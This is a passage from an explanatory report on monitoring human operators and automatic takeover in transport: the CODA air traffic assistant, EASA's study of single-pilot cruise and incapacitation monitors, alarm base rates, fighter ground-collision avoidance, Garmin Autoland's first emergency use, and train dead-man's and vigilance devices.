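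This guideline makes it harder for CODA to increase the number of flights a sector can handle. Bonelli found no measurable increase but expects that CODA will probably allow one. But if the controller must be able to take back every flight at any moment, the safe number of flights still depends on what one person can manage without the AI. CODA could make handling that many flights less tiring, or let managers plan closer to the limit. Raising the limit would require a different fallback, such as a second controller or an AI that can keep its flights apart until help arrives.

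### What controllers asked for

Veyrié and colleagues held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight instructors from ENAC in Toulouse, each with more than 15 years' experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. Only two controllers attended the last session, which produced the most specific requests. Besides a longer veto, controllers wanted:

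- to see what CODA is doing, with task codes they can understand;
- notice of a change in automation about five minutes ahead;
- a symbol on the radar screen beside anything CODA has changed;
- a brief alert such as "FATIGUE", with details of their mental state only on request;
- an alert to the supervisor in case of overload or fatigue;
- training, and moderate use so that they keep their skills.

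Controllers would also want to see the system help during five to ten minutes of heavy traffic before they trusted it. One condition was that they should not "lose time by checking", but something close to that happened in Madrid a few months later.

Controllers want five minutes' notice, which is hard to provide with a trigger based on EEG. A traffic forecast can show a peak before it arrives, but a drop in vigilance may be visible only once it has begun, and the forecasts of vigilance were among the weakest. To give that notice, a system would have to rely mainly on traffic and tasks, and use the sensors for occasional corrections.

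Marsman and colleagues drew up fourteen adaptation strategies and fifteen interface guidelines from the literature and their own experience, then discussed them with three former controllers. The controllers said that some stress makes a controller more efficient, so detecting stress is not in itself a reason to act. One strategy is therefore for CODA to distinguish effective from ineffective stress by considering how well the controller's actions are working, which requires a measure of performance as well as EEG.

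The former controllers also proposed redefining "critical" tasks as those that need action within a limited time, and thought CODA could help substantially with them. However, another strategy reserves all critical tasks for the controller. Veyrié and colleagues instead divide tasks by purpose. CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the same change is left to the controller if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. This rule is harder to apply in practice because one speed change can serve both purposes, and the software has to identify which one the controller has in mind.

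### Forecasting load from traffic alone

Flow managers already forecast controllers' workload without measuring brain activity. They count how many flights will enter a sector in an hour, or be in it at once, and compare the count with the sector's limit. If the forecast is too high, they can split the sector between two teams of controllers, reroute some flights, or hold departures on the ground. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU's research website CORDIS, lists sector splitting among the actions that CODA's assistant might request.

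An hourly count of aircraft entering a sector can miss short peaks. If 40 aircraft enter evenly over an hour and each stays 12 minutes, about eight are there at any time. If 20 of them arrive within 15 minutes, the number reaches 16, although the hourly count is still 40. Counting the aircraft present at once shows this peak, but not whether they are following each other along one route or crossing at several points. Complexity measures are meant to capture that difference by adding features such as climbing aircraft and crossing routes.

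According to Cañas and colleagues, decades of attempts to calculate complexity from traffic alone have largely failed, because complexity also depends on how the controller processes the traffic. They cite Sperandio's 1978 study of French controllers, who planned each aircraft's path individually in light traffic but switched to a fixed method for all aircraft when their workload became too high. The fixed method took less thought but made flights less comfortable for passengers. Controllers who change methods like this can handle more aircraft without a matching rise in effort, so an aircraft count may overstate their load. The count may understate their load when a storm blocks the standard routes and the usual methods stop working.

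Traffic forecasts still have practical advantages. Anyone can check them afterwards against the flights that arrived, and their errors are relatively mild. A false forecast of overload may delay passengers or lead to a second team being called in unnecessarily, but it does not take an aircraft away from a controller who is already handling it.

They also predict further ahead. Flow managers may have to decide an hour or more before a flight reaches the sector whether to hold it. The EEG of the controller on duty now is of little use for that decision, and someone else may be at the screen by then because of a break or a shift change.

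### What a reading of the controller could add

Measuring the controller's state with sensors could help in the next few minutes, when traffic is already in the sector and the controller is coping less well than another would, perhaps because of poor sleep or illness. It could also prevent unnecessary help for a controller who is handling heavy traffic easily. Both uses require sensors that measure the individual accurately. Bonelli concludes that EEG assessed all four states reliably, whereas Veyrié and colleagues call for more research because many other factors affect the same signals.

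Some support comes from *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), which analysed 17 professional controllers under nearly constant traffic. In each phase they handled more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. They worked for eight minutes with extra automated tools, eight without them, and a final eight with the tools back but faulty. An index computed from five EEG measures correlated strongly with performance. An aircraft count could not have followed the changes in performance, because traffic barely varied.

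However, the tools changed in the same order for everyone, so software given only a list of which tools were working might have predicted performance too. The performance score was also indirect, since it combined an expert's rating, the controllers' satisfaction with their own work and how quickly they answered a pop-up question. The meaning of the signals is not settled either. The study treats stronger beta waves at the front of the head as a sign of lower vigilance, while NASA's engagement index treated them as a sign of higher engagement.

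CODA's rules would make a better test fairly easy, because the mental-state reading is an optional input. Researchers could give the same controllers the same traffic and the same AI twice, once with the sensors included in the decision and once with only traffic and task data. Both conditions would have to allow automatic transfers. Under the rules as written, the version without sensors can only recommend transfers, so any difference in results could come from automatic assignment rather than from EEG. The test should measure conflicts, late instructions and missed calls rather than the EEG score. It would need about 34 controllers to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation.

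Veyrié and colleagues propose comparing CODA with fixed levels of automation, which would show whether adaptation helps but not whether the sensors do. The sensors can make a difference only when they lead to a different decision than the traffic forecast would. If both lead to the same decision in 95% of minutes, they differ for only about two minutes of a 45-minute session. Researchers would learn more by deliberately creating conditions where the two differ, for example by testing controllers in moderate traffic after a night shift and in heavy traffic after a good night's sleep.

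## Monitoring a lone airline pilot: the European study of reduced crews

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours during the cruise on a long flight while the other slept. A controller who gets no useful help from CODA can still turn to a supervisor or a nearby colleague, but this pilot would have nobody else awake in the cockpit. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and eMCO would let airlines carry fewer.

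European rules require two pilots on jet airliners but already allow one of them to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether a much longer sleep could be equally safe. The study included a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and produced a series of reports with Alex Rutten as first author.

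### What the second pilot notices

Airlines train pilots to watch each other. Under a rule described by Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, a pilot should strongly suspect a problem if a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is straying well off its planned path. The report also cites a 1971 experiment on subtle incapacitation, in which detecting the simulated problem took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 1.5 minutes on average.

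American accident data from the 1980s suggest that a second pilot matters. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, count 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Another 32 incapacitations on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the danger of eMCO, because its lone pilot would be cruising on autopilot with a colleague asleep on board.

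With eMCO, software would have to watch the flying pilot in place of the second pilot. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that equal safety requires a monitor that detects incapacitation and reacts to it about as well as a colleague does. This is much harder than what monitors did in the earlier cases. A colleague who is unsure can ask the pilot a question and judge the answer, but the monitor has to classify the pilot as fit or unfit from its signals. If it wrongly classifies an incapacitated pilot as fit, it won't wake the other pilot.

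### Sudden, gradual and subtle incapacitation

Sudden incapacitation comes without warning, for example from a stroke, a faint or an epileptic seizure. Gradual incapacitation causes warning symptoms such as nausea, headache or chest pain, so the pilot may be able to call for help. Subtle incapacitation is a mild loss of alertness or judgement that is hard for others to notice. Fatigue, lack of oxygen or preoccupation with personal problems can cause it, and the pilot may deny it or be unaware of it.

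These differences determine what a monitor has to measure. A pilot who has fainted stops moving, but a confused pilot may keep talking and pressing buttons. Some dangerous states may not affect alertness. In the Germanwings crash of 2015, a co-pilot alone in the cockpit deliberately flew into a mountain. A monitor designed to detect sleep or collapse would probably have detected nothing wrong.

No single instrument covers all these states, according to the incapacitation report. It assesses the main candidates roughly as follows:

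| Method | What it can indicate | Difficulties in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | A stopped heart; workload, stress and fatigue less directly | A disturbed signal can cause a false alert; chest electrodes are intrusive and wristbands less accurate |
| Eye camera | Closed eyes, staring, direction of gaze | Sunglasses, changing light, drooping eyelids, a turned head |
| EEG | Sleep or dozing, as opposed to concentration | Electrodes on the head; electromagnetic interference |
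| Near-infrared light (blood oxygen in the brain) | Changes in brain activity | Slow response, long calibration, hard to process in real time |
| Skin conductance | Changes in emotional arousal | Needs a reference recording of several minutes |
| Use of the controls | No inputs, or inputs that make no sense | Long stretches of cruise need no inputs |

Breathing rate and blood oxygen can also reveal death or a shortage of oxygen. Combining methods makes sense, but pilots have to accept wearing or facing the equipment. The final report rules out EEG and electrical heart recordings as too invasive, which leaves mainly cameras and monitoring how pilots use the controls. European privacy law may restrict the choice further.

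According to Rutten and colleagues, all these sensors give many false warnings on a sensitive setting and warn too late on a cautious one. With current algorithms, the system can reliably detect that a pilot is asleep or dead only after several minutes. That delay may be tolerable in a steady cruise, but after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness.

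### One true alarm in 225

The incapacitation report puts medical incapacitation in flight at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of them and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In a million hours, it would give

- 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.4455 true alarms
- 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 false alarms

About one alarm in 225 would be true, and perfect sensitivity would raise that only to one in 223. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to give no more than one false alarm in about 2.2 million hours.

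The assumed monitor is already extremely good, with one false alarm in 10,000 hours. The earlier example classifier, with a specificity of 90% in one-minute windows, would give about 60,000 false alarms in the same time.

If only one alarm in 225 is true, the break-even rule justifies acting on an alarm when the loss a true one prevents is more than 224 times the harm of acting needlessly. Waking a colleague probably meets this test, since a false alarm only interrupts their sleep and a true one may save an airliner. Diverting the flight automatically, or locking a healthy pilot out of the controls, is much harder to justify. The monitor could also prompt the pilot to respond first, which would stop most false alarms from reaching the colleague.

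Pilots would hear these alarms too rarely to develop the alarm fatigue seen in hospital nurses. An airline with 500,000 hours of single-pilot cruise a year would have about 50 false alarms a year and a real incapacitation every four or five years. But hardly any pilot would experience a real alarm, so a pilot woken at night would have good reason to expect a false one.

Missed cases matter as well. In its rule of thumb for medical risk, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, assumes that a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. A monitor that misses one case in a hundred reduces it by a factor of 100 at most. The comparison is rough because ICAO's rule is built around take-off and landing, when a pilot's collapse is most dangerous.

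### The answer depends on what counts

The figure of 0.45 comes from a study of American airline pilots in the 1990s, but its unit is uncertain. The incapacitation report gives it per million hours in one chapter and per 10 million in its conclusion, so one of the two must be a mistake. The later report on single-pilot flying repeats the lower rate. If that rate were right, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be true.

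The 6,300 respondents to the study's own survey, however, reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague once per 10,000 flight hours on average, over 200 times the medical rate. They seem to have defined incapacitation much more broadly. Many described colleagues falling asleep, and fatigue was the most frequently mentioned cause, ahead of stomach upsets. A few very high answers also raised the average. An airline would still want to know that a pilot had fallen asleep, even if sleep falls outside the medical definition.

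The definition of incapacitation also affects certification. Rutten and colleagues treat a failure to detect incapacitation as a "major" failure, which European rules allow at most about once per 100,000 flight hours. Medical incapacitations are so rare that, if the limit covers only those that go undetected, an aircraft with no monitor would have a failure rate 22 times lower than the limit. If subtle cases count too, the limit is much harder to meet. Pilots in the survey noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 hours, so a monitor could miss no more than about one case in 230. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only if the regulator specifies which states the monitor must detect.

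### Drowsiness is common

A survey published in October 2026 suggests how often pilots struggle to stay awake. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, commissioned it from the consultancy Baines Simmons. The online poll ran from 4 August to 7 September and drew 7,198 responses to its central questions, according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026).

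The headline result was that 76.8% of pilots had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, notes that the question also covered head nodding and fighting to keep one's eyes open. These are signs of serious sleepiness, but a pilot fighting to keep their eyes open is still awake.

Participation was voluntary, so tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, and the association that promoted the poll wants stricter limits on working hours. Pilots answered from memory, and their answers do not give a rate per flight. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) reported almost the same figure, 75%, from the association's 2023 survey, but that survey may have the same bias.

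Other evidence also suggests that fatigue is common. Leff cites a field study of 392 aircrew from 24 European airlines. Using sleep diaries, wrist monitors and sleepiness ratings, the study estimated a 15% probability of high fatigue at the start of descent on daytime duties and 34% on night duties. In the survey for EASA's study, pilots reported that about once every 172 hours they asked whether a tired colleague was fit to fly.

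Even a large bias in the 2026 poll would not change the arithmetic much. Suppose each respondent flew 70 hours in the four weeks, and each of the 76.8% had a single episode. That makes about 110 episodes per 10,000 hours. The table applies the same monitor, with 99% sensitivity and one false alarm per 10,000 hours, to each of these rates:

| What the monitor has to detect | Cases per million hours | Share of alarms that are true |
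|---|---|---|
| Medical incapacitation, lower rate | 0.045 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Medical incapacitation, higher rate | 0.45 | 1 in 225 |
| Total incapacitation as pilots reported it | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Microsleep or severe sleepiness, 2026 poll | 11,000 | 99 in 100 |

Even if nine in ten of the pilots who reported an episode were mistaken, 92% of the drowsiness alarms would still be true. With a far worse monitor, which caught half of the reported episodes and gave a false alarm every 100 hours, about one in three alarms would still be true. That is good enough for prompting the pilot, and perhaps for messaging a colleague in the next seat.

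The poll also shows why airlines can't rely on pilots to report fatigue. When fatigue made them unfit for duty, 24.2% of pilots usually flew anyway without reporting it. Only one in three routinely reported being too tired to fly, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). 69.1% were at least somewhat concerned about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty. A cockpit camera could record some of this fatigue, as Guardian did in Croydon, but pilots would probably distrust it too.

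### Monitors that wait for a button press

Airliners can monitor a pilot without a camera or a sensor on the body. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor registers when a pilot uses the autopilot panel, display controls, flight computer or radio switch. If nobody touches any of them for a set time, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears on the alerting display. Boeing suppresses the message below 20,000 feet, during a climb and when the flaps are out.

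In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar system, the Electronic Pilot Activity Monitor, specifically to detect fatigue. It was based on the assumption that a pilot who is dozing off uses the aircraft's systems less. After a period without activity it gave a visual alert, and after another minute it sounded an alarm. Researchers tried it with 28 pilots on 28 flights and found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably. They suggested adding another measure, such as eye movements.

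The difficulty is that an alert pilot in cruise may have nothing to press. Suppose a healthy pilot touches a control every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that a gap lasts longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/10), and there are about six gaps an hour. The choice of timer has these results:

| Timer | False alerts | Delay if the pilot collapses just after touching a control |
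|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | One every 74 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | One every 67 hours | 60 minutes |
| 110 minutes | One every 10,000 hours | 110 minutes |

The pattern holds generally, even though real pilots don't press buttons at random. To match the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, this monitor would have to wait through most of the colleague's sleep before raising an alarm.

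A short timer works better if the alert only asks for a response, since a pilot who is awake can cancel it with one press. The sleeping colleague then has to be woken only if the pilot doesn't answer. This arrangement should detect a collapse or deep sleep, but a drowsy pilot may answer every prompt and doze off again. The San Antonio driver did much the same when he glanced at the road after each chime. A confused pilot may also make many inputs, so detecting subtle incapacitation would require software that can tell whether the inputs make sense.

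### Five crews before dawn

The study's first simulator experiment tested sleep and fatigue. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) planned to test ten crews twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator, but recruitment was difficult, so they tested five crews once each (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*). The pilots arrived at 3 am. At 6:30 the first officer put on an eye mask and went to sleep in the cockpit while the captain flew alone.

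For two crews, the single-pilot period lasted the planned two and a half hours. The resting pilots slept for 99 minutes on average. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed unexpectedly after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance on cockpit naps allows 20 minutes for recovery before the pilot takes control again. In the experiment, the crews with a newly woken pilot dealt with the fire about as quickly as the two crews whose first officers had been awake for longer. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so the captain had to complete the actions alone, with more effort.

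With three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in speed. The finding that one pilot could not help may be more useful, because it shows that a second pilot may be unable to help even when the alarm works.

The captains became more tired and bored while flying alone, although their workload fell. In four of the five crews, pilots reported high fatigue during this period, and several believed they had had microsleeps. The early start must explain some of the fatigue. No crew flew the same stretch with both pilots awake, so the experiment can't show how much came from being alone. But the result fits the underload problem seen at Sandilands, and eMCO removes the colleague whose conversation might keep the pilot awake.

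### An alert pilot can still be wrong

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the second experiment, which took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. One scenario had a passenger whose illness slowly worsened, and the other had two hydraulic failures. In both, the first officer flew alone and had to decide when to call the captain back. The captains waited awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar and returned about two minutes after the call. They then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes, as if recovering from sleep.

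Most participants had trouble keeping to the 15-minute recovery time, and several called a fixed time unrealistic, especially for a captain who returns during an emergency. But a pilot who joins in too early may make poor decisions. A rule based on how the pilot feels would not solve the problem, because people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia.

In the medical scenario, pilots who called for help early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot first chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the captain came back. The pilot who made the mistake was awake and working on the problem, so a monitor for drowsiness or incapacitation would not have raised an alert.

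Almost all participants worried about losing this cross-checking. Software might check some predictable tasks, such as a performance calculation, but current technology cannot check every decision. Better incapacitation sensors would therefore replace only part of what the second pilot does.

### The 2025 conclusion

EASA reported in June 2025 that, with current cockpits as the reference, a level of safety equal to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five main concerns: incapacitation monitoring, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as using the toilet.

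This finding reflects missing evidence. The study's simulator samples were much too small to measure an accident rate for eMCO. The study also did not test the cockpit that manufacturers want to build. In 2022, Airbus listed design aims that included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and limiting the effects of error, but manufacturers gave the researchers no details of how their systems would achieve these aims.

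Manufacturers can fairly reply that the result is weak evidence about a future aircraft with better automation. They can also point out that controlled naps already leave only one pilot awake for 45 minutes. But they are asking for a longer absence on more flights, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence. Until they do, nobody outside the companies can check whether the monitors work.

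Aeromedical specialists had reached a similar view of the technology. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) describes sensors and algorithms for monitoring incapacitation as either unavailable or not reliable enough. It also argues that eMCO would need a new method of assessing pilots' medical risk, because the current one depends on having a second pilot. The EASA study reaches the same conclusion. Under today's rules, pilots aged 60 to 64 and those whose medical certificates require a co-pilot could not fly the cruise alone.

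Pilots' unions oppose eMCO more broadly. In its position paper, the European Cockpit Association warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Unions want to protect jobs and airlines want to save on wages, but the study supports the unions' main technical objections. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots call the outcome a validation of their concerns and add that it is "not a final verdict".

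### Testing monitors with two pilots on board

EASA now wants to develop the technology before it considers removing anyone from the cockpit. Its longer-term goal is a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's performance and alertness, detects incapacitation and helps prevent security threats. The equipment must first prove beneficial in normal two-pilot flights.

This order has clear advantages. When the monitor gives an alarm, the other pilot can check whether it is correct, so a false alarm does little harm. The monitor could also improve safety immediately, because both pilots can be drowsy at once. It would have to account for authorised naps, or it would report each one as an incapacitation.

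Testers could gather some of the necessary evidence quickly. If a monitor gave no false alarms in 30,000 flight hours, they could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one per 10,000 hours. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of cases, it would have to catch 299 in a row. If drowsy episodes are as common as the 2026 poll suggests, 299 of them would occur in about 27,000 hours, although testers would need a reliable independent way to identify each one.

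Medical incapacitation is too rare for the monitor to be tested on real cases in flight. At 0.45 cases per million hours, collecting 299 cases would take about 660 million flight hours, or more than 1,300 years for an airline flying 500,000 hours a year. Testers will have to rely on simulated collapses, hospital recordings and analysis of how the monitor can fail, all of which leave doubt about how it would perform on a real pilot in flight.

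Two-pilot flights also can't fully show how pilots behave alone. Conversation and shared tasks help keep pilots awake, and the final report found no good evidence on the effects of long periods alone in the cockpit. A monitor that works well with two pilots would still need testing on lone pilots, perhaps at first with a second pilot awake outside the cockpit.

In January 2025, EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it made any new crew rules part of its smart cockpit work instead of starting a separate rulemaking, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* suggests that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may remain at the research stage for years.

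In late 2026, the smart cockpit is still a development plan. EASA extended its European safety plan through 2026 and expected to finish a full revision towards the end of the year, to apply from 2027. The revision should show whether the 2030 date still holds and what evidence manufacturers must produce before then.

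## Automatic takeover triggered by the vehicle's path or the operator's silence

A monitor for a lone airline pilot would have to judge whether the pilot is fit to fly. Fighter jets, small aircraft and trains already have systems that take control without making that judgement. These systems act when the vehicle is about to hit something or when the operator stops responding. Their record helps to show whether automatic action needs a classifier of the operator's state.

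### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn, becoming disoriented, fixating on a target or taking on too many tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* lists all of these as dangers that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against. The system doesn't have to tell them apart, because the same manoeuvre works for all of them:

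1. A computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path, including the path it would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. If a later recovery would still clear the ground, it does nothing.
4. At the last moment when a recovery will work, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

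Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. It takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 *g*, five times the force of gravity. If its speed stays constant, the height it loses in the pull-up is

(*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos 30°) ÷ (*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared and *n* is 5. That gives 134 metres. With the 100 metres lost during the roll, the recovery has to start 234 metres above the ground, or 2.3 seconds before impact.

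A warning would have to sound a second or two earlier to give the pilot time to react, when a pilot making a low attack may be fully in control and about to pull up. By 2.3 seconds, almost every pilot who is conscious and aware of the ground will have pulled up. Waiting until then therefore removes most of the false alarms, if the map and the prediction are right.

Under a design rule from Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Unwanted pull-ups could be dangerous and would give pilots good reason to switch the system off. The system also has an override, according to Defence Blog.

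Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, which is probably an earlier count. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one of the clearest cases, in which a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre and the F-16 rolled upright automatically. Deciding whether the system saved a conscious pilot takes slightly more judgement, because the pilot might have recovered later by pulling up harder than the system does.

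The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, so the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The count of saves doesn't include any crashes the system failed to prevent or any times it activated unnecessarily.

Larger aircraft are harder to protect. Rutten and colleagues note that the US military has tested Auto GCAS on transports and bombers, which can't manoeuvre as hard as fighters. If the aircraft in the example could pull only 2 *g*, it would have to start its recovery 613 metres above the ground, or 6.1 seconds before impact. An alert pilot might still be planning to pull up at that point, so reaching it would be weaker evidence that something was wrong.

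### Autoland

Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft without a pilot. According to The Air Current, its direct inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure. The pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before the jet crashed, killing all six people on board.

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US aviation regulator, lists three ways in which Autoland can start:

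- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If there is no response, Autoland activates.
- The aircraft makes an automatic emergency descent, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. The system then checks for a response, and activates if there is none.

According to Rutten and colleagues, Autoland can also activate when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft's systems. This matters if the pilot collapses while the autopilot is flying smoothly and no passenger is there to press the button.

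Once active, Autoland transmits an emergency code and a Mayday call, then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It chooses an airport based on weather, wind, runway length and whether it has a control tower. It then flies there, avoiding terrain and significant weather, and lands. A pilot can cancel it at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

However, Autoland can't detect other aircraft or closed runways, and it doesn't follow controllers' instructions. If it loses its GPS signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. After landing, the aircraft blocks the runway. A false activation can therefore disrupt other flights, even if the aircraft lands safely. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* advises air traffic organisations to consider in advance how their controllers would handle such a landing.

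### The first emergency use

Until December 2025, Autoland had been proven only in tests, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). On 20 December, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing away from Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft automatically started an emergency descent, and Autoland engaged and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. On the way, the aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

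The announcement was wrong. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that reports of incapacitation came solely from the automatic messages. The pilots had chosen to leave the system on because they were in cloud above mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

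AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) also reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, which has an interest in defending its crew, provided the explanation for leaving Autoland on. The FAA, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), confirmed only that the pilot lost contact with controllers and that the system activated.

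The operator also called the system "all-or-nothing". The pilots could not hand over the flying and keep the other tasks, and they could communicate only within the system's limits. A design that let a conscious pilot take back just the radio might have prevented hours of false reports.

Autoland gave a false alarm about pilot incapacitation. But the aircraft did have an emergency, and landing soon was a sensible response whether or not the pilots were conscious. An automatic action is safer when it suits several possible causes, because the system can be wrong about the cause without doing much harm.

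By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and this was still its only recorded activation in real use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because the true success rate could be as low as 5% at 95% confidence.

The shortage of false activations is more informative. If the fleet averaged 1,000 aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year for six years, it flew 1.2 million hours. Over those hours, the hypothetical monitor for a lone airline pilot, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours, would have produced 120 false alarms. Pilots may have answered many of Autoland's prompts, or cancelled activations that nobody recorded, but in those cases the chance to respond worked as intended. At the higher airline rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per million hours, the same flying would include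 only about half a case, so it is not surprising that Autoland has not yet rescued an incapacitated pilot.

### The pedal at Waterfall

Trains commonly use two kinds of device to detect that a driver has stopped responding. A dead-man's control is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position, and the train brakes if the driver lets go. If the driver does nothing for a set period, a vigilance device, called an alerter in the United States, shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes.

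On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station in New South Wales, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, found it highly probable that the driver became incapacitated soon after leaving the station, possibly because of heart disease. The train accelerated at full power to about 117 km/h. The curve had a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the train would overturn there at about 110 km/h.

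The driver could keep the brakes off by twisting a handle or by holding a foot pedal in its middle position. Too much or too little pressure on the pedal would cut the power and apply the brakes. The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators tested the pedal with police volunteers of similar build who pretended to be unconscious. They found that a person weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet forward on the pedal, could hold it in position with just the weight of their legs.

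The forces needed to set and hold the pedal help explain why. On the trains investigators measured, drivers had to press the pedal with 84 to 96 newtons to set it, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The lower holding force keeps the train from making an emergency stop every time a driver shifts their feet, but it also makes the pedal easier for an unconscious driver to hold down.

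The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. An instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal, and in 1991 the manufacturer agreed that this was theoretically possible for a driver of more than 115 kg. Some drivers also defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching marks in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them.

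The other safeguard was the guard at the back of the train, who had an emergency brake. He had not been trained to recognise a speeding train. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

The train had no vigilance device. A study for the inquiry concluded that the type on some of the railway's other trains would have prevented the accident by slowing the train in time. The margin was small, because the driver probably last moved a control about 70 seconds before the train overturned, and only devices that adjust to the train's speed and the driver's actions could go from waiting to braking in less than 60 seconds. The ministry warned that a train could get into danger faster than any vigilance device can respond, so it can't fully replace a dead-man's control.

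The investigators also listed a speed-limiting system among the missing defences. Such a system, like the beacons that now stop speeding trams in Croydon, would have worked regardless of the driver's condition.

### Drivers who answer without paying attention

Vigilance devices are designed on the assumption that a driver who responds is alert. In 1990, two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, killing three people. One of the drivers testified that his vigilance device had gone off about halfway through a siding and that he had reset it. His train then ran past a signal. The NTSB concluded that he had been asleep, distracted or inattentive.

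Pressing a button once takes little awareness, but it is less clear whether a driver can keep doing it while half asleep. A post on the Trains Magazine forum quotes the NTSB's analysis of a later collision at Anding, where one train had no alerter. An alerter would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes after that train passed a warning signal. The investigators thought it unlikely that the engineer could have reset it by reflex each time without becoming more aware.

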